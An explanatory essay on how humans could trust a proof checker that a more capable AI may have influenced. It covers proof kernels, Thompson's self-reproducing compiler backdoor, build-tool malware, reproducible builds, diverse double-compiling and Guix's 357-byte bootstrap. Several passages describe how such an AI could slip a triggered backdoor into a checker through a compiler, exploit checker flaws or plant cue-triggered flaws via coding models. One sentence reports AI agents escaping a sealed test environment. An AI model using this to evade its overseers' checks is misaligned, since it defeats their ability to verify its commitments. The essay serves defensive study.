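# Trusting a proof checker that a more capable AI may have helped to make

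## What must be right before an accepted proof can be believed

A proof checker is a program that reads a mathematical argument written in a formal language and tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by the rules of a fixed logic. The first came from Automath, a project the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn started in the late 1960s. Mathematicians now use such programs on proofs too long for anyone to check by hand, and engineers use them to show that software does what it should. Barendregt and Wiedijk, in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, sort theorems by who or what can verify them. A student can verify that the square root of 2 is irrational, Fermat's Last Theorem needs a specialist (twelve refereed it), and the Four Colour Theorem can be verified only by computer.

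In an agreement with an AI more capable than they are, people would need a computer to check many of the important claims. Suppose the AI has agreed never to start a new copy of itself without human approval, and a program called the guard controls its access to the machines that could run a copy. The AI offers a proof that the guard never lets an unapproved copy through. The proof fills several gigabytes, and nobody on the human side can follow the reasoning. So they run a checker, it prints "accepted", and they have to decide how far to trust that result.

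A checker's acceptance of a proof can be worth a great deal, because a correct checker tests whether every step follows and gives the same verdict whoever wrote the proof, even a liar. As Abrahamsson (2022) observes in *A Verified Theorem Prover for Higher-Order Logic*, machine checking replaces the reader's worry about whether the proof is correct with a worry about whether the tool is correct, and the more capable AI may have helped make that tool.

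### Kernels, certificates and compilers

People usually write formal proofs in a proof assistant, which is software for stating definitions and theorems in a formal language and checking their proofs. Examples are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and HOL Light. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025), which used Lean to settle some 22 million questions in algebra, divides Lean into three parts. The first is the kernel, a small part that alone decides whether to accept a proof. The second is a much richer programming language, in which users can write proofs more easily and run programs that search for missing steps. Lean translates all of this into the kernel's simpler language before the kernel checks it, so mistakes in the search programs do no harm. The third part is a compiler.

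A compiler translates source code, the text that programmers write and read, into an executable, the machine instructions that a chip runs. People avoid reading executables when they can. A specification is the formal statement of what a program is supposed to do, and proving a program correct always means proving that it meets some specification.

Some claims come from solvers, programs that look for values that make a formula true. When a solver answers "satisfiable", it can print the values, and anyone can try them. When it answers "unsatisfiable", there are no values to try. Philipp (2026) points out in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that security often depends on this second answer, because it is the one that means no attack path exists. To make it checkable, the solver can produce a certificate, a written record of its reasoning that another program can check step by step.

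The trusted computing base is all the software and hardware whose failure could let a false claim pass. For a proof checker, it includes the kernel, the compiler that built it, the operating system and the chip. It excludes the certificate and whatever produced it, which is the reason for having a checker.

### Checking a refutation by hand

*Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) distinguishes checking a proof from finding one by whether the work can be bounded in advance. Given a statement and a candidate proof, one can calculate beforehand a limit on how many steps the check will take. A search has no such limit in general, and even after a million failures the searcher cannot tell whether no proof exists or the next candidate will succeed. A more capable searcher changes the order in which candidates turn up but not which of them are proofs, so a weak party with a correct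 checker can judge a candidate as reliably as a stronger party could.

A small case, which Philipp uses to explain certificates, shows what the checker actually does. Let x and y each be true or false, and take four clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The four clauses could together describe what would have to hold for an unapproved copy to get past the guard. Values that satisfy all four clauses would then be a breach, and a proof that no such values exist would show that the AI's term is safe. One could try all four combinations of two variables, but not every combination of ten thousand. A certificate for the larger problem would still work in the same way as this two-step one.

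Step 5 adds the clause "x" and cites clauses 1 and 2. To check it, assume that x is false. Clause 1 then requires y to be true, but clause 2 requires either x to be true or y to be false. This is a contradiction, so x must be true, and "x" joins the list as clause 5.

Step 6 adds the empty clause, which has no alternatives, so nothing can satisfy it. The step cites clauses 5, 3 and 4. Clause 5 forces x to be true, clause 3 then forces y to be true, and clause 4 requires at least one of them to be false. This time the contradiction follows without any assumption, so the four original clauses cannot all be true.

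The checker does this mechanically. It goes through the cited clauses in order, records the value that each one forces, and at the end tests whether the last clause is false. Suppose its author left out that final test. If we delete clause 4 from the formula and from the citation, the three remaining clauses are satisfiable (make x and y both true), so a breach exists. Step 5 still passes, correctly. In step 6 the checker gets x from clause 5 and y from clause 3, then reaches the end of the citation without a contradiction. A correct checker would reject the step, but the faulty one treats reaching the end as success, adds the empty clause, and reports that no breach is possible.

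The faulty checker still accepts every good certificate, so its users could run it for years without noticing the omission, as long as no one gave it input designed to fool it. Philipp found this fault in lrat-check, a checker in real use.

### A broken logic and a broken program

A kernel can go wrong in two ways. Its logic may be unsound, meaning that the rules allow someone to derive a falsehood, or its program may be incorrect, meaning that it accepts steps the rules forbid. Kang and Kim stress that neither soundness nor correctness guarantees the other.

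Early versions of the HOL proof assistant had a flaw in their logic. They let users introduce a new constant c by an equation c = t. Gordon, in *From LCF to HOL*, recalls that the rules for definitions seemed "obviously correct" until Mark Saaltink and Roger Jones independently noticed that they could produce a contradiction. The problem involved types, the kinds of thing that a formula can be about. Suppose t is the statement "any two things of type A are equal", where A can stand for any type. The statement is true of a type with one member and false of a type with two. But the name c doesn't record which type A stands for, so a user could prove that c is true using one type and that c is false using another. Even a program that implemented these rules correctly would have allowed the contradiction. Extra conditions on the rule fixed the problem. Lean's kernel had the opposite problem,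 faulty code implementing sound rules, according to a July 2026 release note (Lean 2026).

Every statement follows from a contradiction, so a party that can get the kernel to accept a single proof of "false" can get it to accept any promise it likes. Bolan and colleagues call a kernel fault that allows this a soundness bug.

A consistent logic with a modest amount of arithmetic cannot prove a false claim of the form "this program never does that", so consistency is all one must assume about such a logic to believe its proofs of these claims. Kang and Kim give the argument. Suppose the logic proves that the guard never lets an unapproved copy through, but on some input the guard does let one through after a finite number of steps. Anyone can confirm this by running the program that far, and any logic with a modest amount of arithmetic can prove the outcome of a finite run. The logic then proves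 both the claim and its negation, so it is inconsistent. Consistency has to be assumed because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent logic with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. A stronger logic may prove it, but then one must assume that the stronger logic is consistent.

### Six conditions

For "accepted" to imply that the AI has kept its term, all of the following must hold:

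1. The logic is consistent.
2. The kernel's source code accepts only derivations that the logic allows.
3. The compiler produced an executable that does what the source code prescribes.
4. The hardware carries out the executable's instructions correctly, and the operating system does not interfere.
5. The display shows people the statement that the kernel checked, the assumptions behind it and the verdict that the kernel reached.
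6. The statement means what the parties meant.

Believing an accepted proof requires trusting the compiler that built the checker and, if the claim concerns a running program such as the guard, the compiler that built that program. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, by ammkrn, says that a theorem about a program's source needs trust only in the kernel, while extending it to the compiled program's behaviour adds that program's compiler to the trusted base. Hardware can also be wrong, and the standard example, which Barendregt and Wiedijk mention, is the 1994 Pentium bug, which made a mass-market processor get certain divisions wrong.

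The display is easier to overlook. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, separates two questions, "is it a theorem?" and "what theorem is it?", and notes that discussions of reliability tend to stop at the first. The kernel works on a data structure, but people read text that other code has printed from it. If that code drops a "not" or omits an assumption, even a flawless kernel offers no protection, and the proof is far too big for anyone to search for what the printout left out. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, imagines a contractor who does substandard work on a verified operating system and hides it by tampering with how the software displays formulas. Even a one-word verdict can mislead. Philipp describes a deliberately altered checker that passed formal verification and printed "verified" for every proof it had rejected.

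No machine can settle whether the statement means what the parties meant, because what they meant is in their heads. If the formal definition of "copy" covers only exact duplicates, an AI that changed one number in its weights before launching would break the agreement, but the theorem would still be true. Kang and Kim add that, for any claim about a deployed system, the theorem is about a mathematical model of the guard, so somebody must also judge whether the real guard can do things the model cannot. Their example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a sealed test environment through a package registry. The tests had treated the registry as a channel for fetching software, but it could also send requests to other servers. A proof of safety for a model in which the registry could only fetch software would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped.

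### Why kernels are small

One could prove the checker correct, but then something must check that proof. Barendregt (2007), in *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry*, says that to stop the regress the last tool in the line must have "a basic simplicity". Pollack says the reader should be able to read and understand the checker's source as one does an ordinary proof, and so come to believe a long derivation by way of a short program. This only works if the program is short. Pollack passes on J Moore's remark that for years anyone who wanted to believe the theorems checked by the prover NQTHM would have done better to read all the proofs, because the code was longer. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes a system for code that comes with a proof of its own safety, a situation rather like the one between people and the AI. Its trusted base is under 2,700 lines, including the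 logic and the definition of "safe".

Two designs keep the critical part small. The first comes from Robin Milner, whose 1972 proof checker at Stanford stored every proof in full and ran out of memory. For its successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner kept the theorems and discarded the proof steps. To make this safe, Milner made "theorem" a protected data type. Its starting values are the axioms, only the logic's rules of inference can produce new values, and the programming language prevents any other code from creating one. Users can then add proof-search programs of any complexity, because any theorem these programs return must have been derived through the rules.

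The second is the de Bruijn criterion. A proof assistant satisfies it if it can write out the whole low-level proof, so that a small independent program can check it again. The file may be huge. Paulson thinks the criterion's advocates look down on Milner's approach without much reason, and for ordinary mathematics he seems right. The criterion matters more between parties who distrust each other, because Milner's design leaves no record that a doubter could take away, so the doubter has to trust the kernel that ran. If the human side has the full proof, they can check it on a machine they chose, using a checker they wrote. Paulson grants that this is the criterion's main selling point.

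A small kernel helps most with the second condition, correct source code. It helps little with the compiler and the chip, which are enormous. Pollack doubts that anyone could come to believe those are correct by understanding them directly. A formal proof that they work would be too long to read, so believing it would require a checker we already trust.

### Three ways to influence a checker

To get a false claim accepted, a stronger party could choose the proofs that the checker reads, write the checker's code, or influence the compilers and chips that the checker depends on. Each method needs a different defence.

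Suppose the AI only supplies the proofs, and the checker was written by people and stays fixed. To get a false statement accepted, the AI needs a flaw already in the checker, such as the missing test above, and a file that exploits it. Skill at finding proofs doesn't help against a correct checker, but it may help greatly in finding such a flaw. Lean's manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may attack the system, and it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For these it recommends a tool named comparator. The user writes the statement in a separate file, and the tool builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox. The kernel then replays the proof outside the sandbox, and the tool compares the statement proved with the user's, in case it was switched. An independent kernel, which is a second checker for the same language written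 by different people, guards against flaws in the first. According to Lean's documentation, turning on the second kernel reduces the assumption "the Lean kernel is correct" to "at least one of the two is correct". This is a real improvement, though one file might exploit a different flaw in each.

An AI that writes the checker can add a flaw instead of relying on an existing one, and a well-designed flaw would look like an oversight. The missing conflict test could be accidental or deliberate, and the code doesn't show which. People can defend against this by reading the source, or by demanding a proof that the source meets a specification and reading the specification instead. An independent kernel helps only if the same AI did not also write it.

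An AI that can influence the compilers and chips doesn't need to change the source code. People may read every line of the kernel, understand it, and be right that it is correct, while the executable does something else. Pollack finds it "incredible" that independent platforms would erroneously agree on a bad proof. For accidental faults that is surely right, since two unrelated bugs will hardly ever favour the same false theorem. But if one party has influenced both platforms, they are not independent, and their agreement is weak evidence. Paulson says that defending a proof assistant against deliberate sabotage "smacks of paranoia". That is a reasonable view when checking a colleague's mathematics, but harder to accept when the supplier is more capable than the user and gains from a false acceptance. Philipp's system is designed so that users need not trust the AI agents that wrote it or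 the solvers it checks, but it does not account for attacks on the hardware, the operating system or the build machine.

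## Thompson's compiler, which hid a change from its own source code

In June 1974 two US Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, described how an intruder could defeat people who had read every line of a system's source code. They had been testing Multics, then the most secure operating system on the market. *Multics Security Evaluation: Vulnerability Analysis* (Karger and Schell, 1974) discusses "trap doors", hidden changes that let an intruder back in later. A trap door in an executable is invisible to anyone reading the source code, but recompiling the system removes it. The Pentagon's contract required the manufacturer, Honeywell, to deliver the source code so that the Pentagon could recompile it, as Karger and Schell (2002) recall in *Thirty Years Later*.

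Karger and Schell's way around this was to put the trap door in the compiler. Most of the core of Multics was written in a language called PL/I, and so was the PL/I compiler. An intruder could alter the compiler's executable so that it added a trap door whenever it compiled a core module, and copied the alteration into any new compiler it compiled. Recompiling everything would then renew the trap door. They thought this might cost five times as much as their simpler attacks, which had cost less than $4,000 each, and remarked that even several hundred times as much would be a nominal sum to a foreign agent.

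They didn't build it, but they planted a simpler trap door in the Multics development system at MIT, and Honeywell shipped that trap door to the Pentagon. They hinted at it in their report, but nobody found it for about another year.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, read the report and built the compiler version. He made it the subject of his October 1983 lecture for the Turing Award, one of computing's highest honours. The printed version, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), credits the idea to an "Unknown Air Force Document". Karger and Schell sent Thompson a copy.

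### The three stages

Thompson begins with a student puzzle, which is to write a program that prints its own source code. The difficulty is that the program seems to need to contain its whole text, including the part that contains the text. The solution is to store a copy of the program's text with a gap where the stored copy belongs. The program prints the stored text and, on reaching the gap, prints the stored text again in quotation marks. The output is the complete program. Thompson needed two properties of such programs: another program can write one, and it can include any amount of extra material, which it prints along with the rest.

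The second stage concerns self-hosting compilers, which are written in the language they compile, so building one requires an older copy. Thompson gives a harmless example from the C compiler. Suppose its developers want a backslash followed by the letter v to stand for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. They add the rule "backslash-v means character 11" and compile. The new executable contains the number, so they can change the rule to the seemingly circular "backslash-v means backslash-v", and that executable will fill in the 11 when it compiles the changed source. From then on the number appears nowhere in the source, and every compiler gets it from the compiler that built it.

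In the third stage Thompson used both ideas for an attack. The first change made the compiler recognise the source of "login", the program that checks passwords, and compile it so that it also accepted a secret password. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so Thompson added a second change, which made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes, reproducing their text by the method of the first stage. Thompson compiled this source once, installed the result as the official compiler, and restored the original source. The installed compiler then added the secret password to login and both changes to each new copy of the compiler, even though the source of both programs was clean.

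### What became of the original

In 2023 Thompson said publicly that nobody had ever asked for the code, so Russ Cox, a programmer who worked on the Go language, asked for it. Cox (2023), in *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler*, describes the code as 99 lines of C and a 20-line script, dating from between June 1974 and June 1975. Cox ran it on a simulated Unix of the period, where the clean compiler was 10,724 bytes and the corrupted one 12,918. Cox installed the corrupted compiler, rebuilt both the compiler and login from clean source, and logged in as the administrator with the password "codenih". To avoid detection, the attack did nothing when someone asked to see the intermediate text, where its insertions would have been visible. Cox also wrote a version for the modern Go compiler, which also survived a rebuild from clean source.

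Thompson used the original on one group of colleagues at Bell Labs, known as PWB. McIlroy (2021), in the mailing-list thread *Thompson trojan put into practice*, says that someone at PWB noticed an experimental compiler on the research machine and took it. Thompson (2021), replying in the same thread, says that a bug in the attack made the compiler grow by one byte each time PWB rebuilt it, and that PWB experimented until they broke the self-copying part, perhaps without ever understanding it. Plotnick (1983), in *Need trojan horse info*, reposted two messages from 1982 that give different accounts. Dennis Ritchie, Thompson's collaborator, wrote that the attack lasted several months, until somebody copied in a clean executable from another system. John Mashey, who used one of the affected machines, wrote that the attack was discovered because the executable contained a function name that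 appeared nowhere in the source. Linderman (2021), in the 2021 thread, remembers a colleague finding that name, possibly while looking into the extra byte.

The bug and the function name were both mistakes, and the attack would have worked without either. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* warns against assuming that future attackers will be as careless, since it is easy to check that a compiler reproduces itself byte for byte. Cox's copy of the code no longer has the bug.

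### Malware in development tools

Criminals have since spread malicious code through the tools that programmers use, though the best-known cases copy only part of Thompson's design.

In August 2009 Kaspersky Lab (2009) reported a virus called Induc, which spread through Delphi, a system for writing Windows programs. When someone ran an infected program on a machine with Delphi installed, the virus compiled an altered version of a standard library file that practically every Delphi program includes, then deleted the altered source. Delphi programs built on that machine afterwards carried the virus. eWeek's *Security researchers find virus targeting Delphi programs* reports that the security firm Sophos had received over 3,000 different infected programs by 19 August. This first version did nothing except spread. Lipovský (2011) reports in *Win32/Induc.C* that a 2011 version also downloaded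 a password stealer, and thinks Thompson's lecture influenced the original.

Like Thompson's attack, Induc copied itself and infected compiled programs while leaving the programmer's own source clean. But it spread from infected programs to new Delphi installations. It did not change the compiler's executable, so replacing one library file with a clean copy would have cured a machine until someone next ran an infected program.

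XcodeGhost, found in September 2015, resembles Thompson's compiler less closely. Apple's development tool, Xcode, was a download of nearly 3 gigabytes, and Apple's servers were so slow for some Chinese developers that they got it from a file-sharing service instead. Palo Alto Networks' *Novel Malware XcodeGhost Modifies Xcode, Infects Apple iOS Apps* explains that someone had added an extra file to these copies, in a folder that Xcode searches for standard components. Xcode built the file into every app, and the apps then sent details of users' devices to the attackers. Infected apps passed Apple's review. Malwarebytes' *XcodeGhost malware infiltrates App Store* (2015) first counted 39 of them and a day later cited an estimate of nearly 3,500. Unlike Thompson's second change, XcodeGhost didn't copy itself into later versions of the tool it infected, and a check of the installer's digital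 signature revealed the extra file.

The closest thing to a hostile use of the full design may be an anecdote that Wheeler repeats from a programmer named Mike Stute, about a former graduate student who had corrupted a university compiler. The compiler reinfected itself when recompiled and added a secret password to the login program. The evidence is weak, since it is one person's recollection on a website. Still, the scarcity of cases is a poor measure of how hard the attack is. Cox's explanation is that "no one needs Ken's backdoor", because hardly anybody checks whether executables match their source and easier attacks succeed. People relying on a proof checker to hold a more capable AI to an agreement would presumably block the easier attacks first, which would make this one more attractive.

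### From the compiler to the proof checker

The same attack could target a proof checker instead of login. Suppose people write a small, correct checker in C and read every line, but the AI once had a chance to alter the executable of their C compiler. The altered compiler recognises the checker's source and adds a test that makes the checker print "accepted" without checking anything if the proof file contains a certain 128-bit pattern. The AI then submits a worthless proof, containing the pattern, that the guard never lets an unapproved copy through.

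Ordinary testing would not expose this, because the checker treats every other file correctly. A tester who tried a billion random files a second for a century would have about one chance in 10<sup>20</sup> of hitting the pattern. Karger and Schell gave their Multics trap door a key so that neither accident nor quality testing would set it off. A formal proof that the checker's source is correct would not expose the change either, because the proof would not cover the executable. An independent kernel would also be unsafe if the same corrupted compiler built it.

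*A Trustworthy Proof Checker* raises this danger for its own 803 lines of C. It notes that an adversary could have written the compiler and that "all proof verification systems suffer from this problem". It offers two answers. The first, taken from Pollack, is to compile the checker with several different compilers and run all the resulting checkers on the proof. This works as long as at least one of the compilers has not been tampered with and users require every checker to accept the proof. The second is to read the compiled checker's 3,900 machine instructions against the source, which would expose the extra test, provided that the program used to display the instructions shows them accurately. This would be tedious but possible for a checker of this size, and hopeless for a proof assistant the size of Lean.

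### Must you write everything yourself?

Thompson drew a sweeping moral: "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A computer runs executables, not source code.
2. A compiler can produce an executable that does something its source does not prescribe.
3. A compiler altered to do this can pass the alteration on to its successors, so that no source code anywhere contains it.
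4. So reading source code, however carefully, cannot show that an executable is clean.
5. Nothing else can show it either.
6. So you can trust only code that you totally created yourself.

The first three steps are facts, which anyone can confirm by repeating what Cox did, and the fourth follows from them. Thompson never states the fifth, but his moral depends on it, and it is false. People can read executables, and according to Mashey, PWB caught the attack by comparing the names in an executable with the names in its source. People can also rebuild a compiler using a second compiler and compare the results, or build all their software up from a first executable small enough to read. Wheeler, who developed the method that uses a second compiler, argues that the problem was that people had no practical way to verify for themselves that an executable matched its source. Having to trust others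 can't be the problem, he argues, because nobody grows all their own food or builds their own shelter.

The sixth step would be poor advice even if the fifth were true. Someone who writes a new compiler still needs an existing executable to compile it, unless they enter machine instructions by hand, and even then they would be using a chip someone else made. Thompson makes this point too, and adds that a well-placed flaw in a processor's microcode, the instructions built into the chip, would be "almost impossible to detect". By this standard, nobody has ever been entitled to trust a program. Writing a checker yourself also doesn't prevent honest mistakes.

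The fourth step is enough to cause trouble for the human side of an agreement. The humans can let others write the compiler, but they need a way to check the proof checker's executable without using tools the AI could have altered.

### Recognising source code that nobody has written yet

Thompson's attack continues only if the corrupted compiler recognises the next version of its own source code, which the attacker has not seen. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* that a large enough change to the source could end the attack without anyone learning that it had existed.

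Thompson's code was fragile in this way. It looked for one exact line of text in login and three in the compiler. If a programmer had renamed a variable in the login line, the secret password would have vanished from the next build. Renaming one of the other login variables that the inserted text used could have been worse for the attacker, because the compiler would have reported an error about a name that appeared nowhere in the source. A looser pattern would survive more edits, but it would also match programs it was not meant for and might break them visibly.

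Neither Thompson nor Malka and colleagues consider an attacker who is cleverer than all the defenders, so how far such an attacker could escape this limit is a matter of inference. An AI could recognise a proof checker in almost any style of code, but the AI would not be inside the compiler. It would have to write a recogniser in advance, small enough to hide there and good enough to work without the AI's help on code written years later. Better foresight would help, and so would testing the recogniser on thousands of invented checkers. Proof checkers are also fairly easy to recognise, because every independent kernel for a given proof assistant has to read the same file format, so its source is likely to contain the same keywords. A skilled human attacker could use that too. No recogniser can be perfect, since no program can tell from the source alone what every possible program will do,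 but the attacker only needs one that works on the checkers people are likely to write. People could make this harder by disguising the checker's source before compiling it, and the attack would then depend on whether the recogniser still worked on the disguised source.

An attacker can avoid part of the limit without being any more intelligent. Malka and colleagues corrupted a tool that tidies up finished executables in a version of Linux. The tool infected later copies of itself without using any source code, so rewriting the source would not have stopped it. To make a checker accept a false proof this way, an attacker would still have to know how the checker reports its verdict, but that is far less to predict than its source code.

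The recognition problem also changes if the AI helps whenever people write or revise the software. *Beyond Trusting Trust* (2025) argues that a language model used for programming could insert flaws only when its input contains a particular cue, such as a company's copyright notice. The trigger would lie in the model's weights, where it would be harder to find than Thompson's machine instructions. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) extends the worry to coding agents that write new versions of themselves. Such a model could recognise a checker however people had written it. But it produces source code, so a careful reader could find its flaws there, whereas Thompson's did not appear in the source.

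Even a more capable AI needs a way to get its change into an executable. Thompson needed a colleague to take the compiler, and XcodeGhost depended on developers who would not wait for downloads from Apple's servers. A compiler built before the AI existed, and kept where the AI could not reach it, cannot contain the AI's change, however good the AI's recogniser might have been.

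## Two remedies for a corrupted compiler

People can use an old compiler that the AI never touched to check the compiler they want, even if the old one is slow and out of date. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) explains how and proves that the method works under stated assumptions. In 2023, the developers of Guix, a version of Linux, instead built their whole system up from a 357-byte program that a person can read. Both remedies depend on something harder to achieve than it sounds, which is getting exactly the same executable each time one compiles the same source in the same way.

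### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it from the same source gets the same executable, bit for bit. Most people download executables that someone else compiled. Reproducible Builds (2026), the July report of a project that promotes such builds, describes the aim as letting several third parties rebuild a program and agree on whether anyone tampered with it. If an intruder on the build server had added the secret pattern to the proof checker, but the compiler was clean, volunteers who rebuilt the checker elsewhere would get a different file and know that something was wrong.

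Trivial details of the build can prevent this. Many programs store the build date, and some differ when built in another time zone. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project's May report, describes a package that varied because it recorded the version of the build machine's operating system kernel.

Debian is a version of Linux on which many others are based. Since May 2026, its software has blocked new packages that others cannot reproduce, and existing ones that stop being reproducible, from the collection that becomes the next release, according to Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026). Debian said in a follow-up that it would allow exceptions. Among packages that run on any type of processor, 23,371 were reproduced and 414 were not, according to Sibaud's *Reproductibilité obligatoire, tests de paquets binaires et nouvelle architecture* (2026).

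Elsewhere the results are worse. The July report summarises a study of F-Droid, a catalogue of Android apps, in which researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had once confirmed as reproducible. They could still build 83% of them, and 94% of those came out identical. Most failures came from missing components, so anyone who wants to repeat a build in twenty years should store every tool and library it uses. The same report describes a study of 12,180 Python package releases, of which two automatic rebuilding tools reproduced only 15.4% and 19.1% exactly. The researchers' own tool ignores differences it can show to be harmless, which raised the figures to 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that started from equivalent source. Ignoring those differences is sensible for ordinary software. But Wheeler warns that it can be extremely difficult to show that a difference is harmless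 when an adversary may have put it there, so people checking a more capable AI's work would do better to insist on identical files.

Reproducible builds do not stop Thompson's attack. If all the volunteers use the same corrupted compiler, they will all build the same corrupted checker, so matching builds do not show that the checker is uncorrupted.

### Compiling the compiler twice

The idea of using a second compiler as a check came from Henry Spencer, a programmer who posted a few sentences about it in 1998. Wheeler's first paper on it, published in 2005, covered only compilers that compile themselves, and his 2009 dissertation extended it to all compilers.

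Let A be the executable of the suspect compiler, S the source code that supposedly produced it, and T a second compiler. Write c(S, X) for the executable that results from compiling S with X. In the simplest case, where A is supposed to have compiled itself, the procedure is:

1. Compute c(S, A) and check that it equals A. A corrupted compiler passes this test too, but a failure shows that one doesn't know exactly how A was built.
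2. Compute B1 = c(S, T).
3. Compute B2 = c(S, B1).
4. Compare B2 with A, bit for bit.

B1 will almost certainly differ from A, because two compilers rarely choose the same machine instructions. The method requires only that B1 and A behave alike, which they should, since both are executables of the same source. Wheeler complains that readers keep missing this and think two different compilers must produce identical output. If two compilers translate a program that prints 2 + 2, the executables will differ but both will print 4. Here the program is itself a compiler and its output is an executable, so B1 and A should produce the same file when each compiles S.

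Thompson's compiler would have failed this test. When the corrupted executable compiled its clean source, it reproduced itself. An unrelated C compiler would have compiled the same source into a B1 without the hidden change. B1 would have compiled the source into the clean compiler, which is over 2,000 bytes smaller than the corrupted one, so the mismatch would have been obvious.

Often an earlier compiler, whose source is P, built A. In that case B1 is c(P, T) and B2 is c(S, B1), and anyone who wants to rule out malicious code has to read both P and S.

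Double-compiling is safer than using T for everything. An attacker would have to corrupt both A and T to defeat it, whereas people who used only T would depend on it completely, as they had depended on A. T may also be slow or lack features that everyday work needs.

### What the proof assumes

Wheeler's main proof, in the simple case, goes as follows:

1. T translates S accurately. (Assumption.)
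2. S describes a compiler which, if something translates it accurately, will itself translate S accurately. (Assumption.)
3. So B1 translates S accurately.
4. So B2 corresponds exactly to S, meaning that it does what S specifies and nothing more, less or different.
5. So if A is identical to B2, A corresponds exactly to S.

Wheeler found the formal proof with an automatic theorem prover. The proof is only 19 lines long, so a sceptic can check it by hand without trusting the prover.

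The first assumption requires only that T translate this one program accurately. T can otherwise be full of bugs, and can even contain malicious code aimed at other programs. But the proof also assumes that the steps happened as described. The computer that runs T must not interfere, the program that compares the files must report the result correctly, and the copy of A that people test must be the one they use.

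A second proof shows that A and B2 must be identical if A came from S in the way its suppliers say, T is accurate, and the compiler that S describes always gives the same output for the same input on any machine involved. A mismatch therefore shows that at least one of these conditions is false, but not which one. The cause could be an attack, a bug, or a setting that nobody wrote down.

A match is only as reliable as the evidence about T and the machine it ran on. Wheeler says that unless someone has proved both correct, passing the test is more like a legal proof than a mathematical one.

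### Trying it on real compilers

Wheeler applied the method to four compilers. For the first, a small C compiler called tcc, he used GCC, the standard compiler on Linux, as T. The files didn't match. After much work, Wheeler traced the difference to two faults in tcc, neither malicious. One made a self-compiled tcc use six-byte instructions where three-byte ones would have done. The other was that tcc left the last two bytes unset in numbers that need ten bytes but occupy twelve, so those bytes held whatever was already in memory. Once Wheeler had worked around both faults, the files were identical.

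The next two were Lisp compilers that the researcher Goerigk had written to study Thompson's attack, one uncorrupted and one corrupted. Both compiled an ordinary sample program correctly and could reproduce themselves from the uncorrupted source, but they compiled a login program differently. Double-compiling reproduced the uncorrupted executable exactly, but not the corrupted one. A list of the differences showed code for detecting the login program, which an uncorrupted compiler would not need.

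The last was GCC. Wheeler and a colleague first tried to check the GCC executable that came with Fedora, another version of Linux, but had to give up because Fedora had not recorded enough about how it was built. Wheeler then built a copy of GCC 3.0.4 as the suspect and used Intel's C compiler as T. The files differed at first because GCC's build instructions, contrary to their documentation, carried over one library from an earlier stage without recompiling it. Once that was corrected, the files matched.

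The GCC test shows that the method works on a large industrial compiler. But Wheeler made the suspect copy himself, so the test doesn't show that the copies people were downloading were clean. It also left out the assembler and linker, the programs that turn a compiler's output into a finished executable, though Wheeler says they could be included with more work.

That omission matters because Thompson's attack doesn't need a compiler. The corrupted tool in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* only trims finished executables, yet it infected almost every program in a complete graphical installer of NixOS, a version of Linux. If the same corrupted tool had trimmed both A and B2, both could have been infected and still matched. Wheeler addresses this by counting every such tool as part of the compiler under test. This makes the test stronger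 but requires the source of all of them.

### Building a system up from 357 bytes

The tool got into that system through its bootstrap seed, the first executable or executables from which people build all the other software. Guix used to have a large seed too, with a compiler, a C library and dozens of basic tools. According to *The Full-Source Bootstrap* in Guix's manual, that seed was about 250 MB and next to impossible even to inspect.

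Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023) announced a replacement for most of this: a chain of programs that starts with hex0, whose executable is 357 bytes long. Hex0 reads a text file of hexadecimal digits, skips the comments, and writes each pair of digits as one byte. For example, one line of its own source contains the pair "58" and a comment explaining that this instruction fetches the number of arguments the program received. Hex0 writes this pair as a single byte.

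When hex0 reads its own source, it outputs its own executable. Many compilers can do the same, but a person can check hex0's output without any compiler. The source consists of 357 pairs of hexadecimal digits with comments, and each pair is one byte of the executable, so every byte of the executable is visible in the source. Someone with a table of the processor's instructions could verify it by hand. Guix therefore regards the seed as source code and calls the bootstrap "full-source".

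From there each program builds a slightly more convenient one:

1. Hex0 builds hex1, which leads to hex2. These let a programmer label a place in the program and refer to it by the label, instead of counting bytes.
2. M0 adds names for instructions, so that programmers no longer need to write them as numbers.
3. With M0 one can build a compiler for a small part of the C language, and that compiler builds M2-Planet, which handles more of C.
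4. M2-Planet compiles Mes, about 5,000 lines of simple C. Mes runs programs in a language called Scheme, and one of those programs is a fuller C compiler.
5. That compiler builds a modified version of tcc.
6. Tcc leads to GCC 2.95.3, an old version, then to GCC 4.9.4, and from there to the rest of the system, more than 22,000 packages in all.

The chain goes through old versions of GCC because building GCC has required a C++ compiler since 2013, and nothing earlier in the chain can compile C++. The same problem has slowed work on other processors. The first version of GCC to support RISC-V processors already needed C++, so developers had to add that support to an older version. When Guix announced the chain, it worked only on x86 processors, the kind in most PCs.

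The two remedies can also be combined. Developers compiled Mes on three versions of Linux, each with a different major version of GCC, and got the same executable each time. Wheeler believes this was the first public use of double-compiling by anyone but him, but points out that the three systems shared much of their software and that all three compilers were GCC. The developers later repeated the test with tcc.

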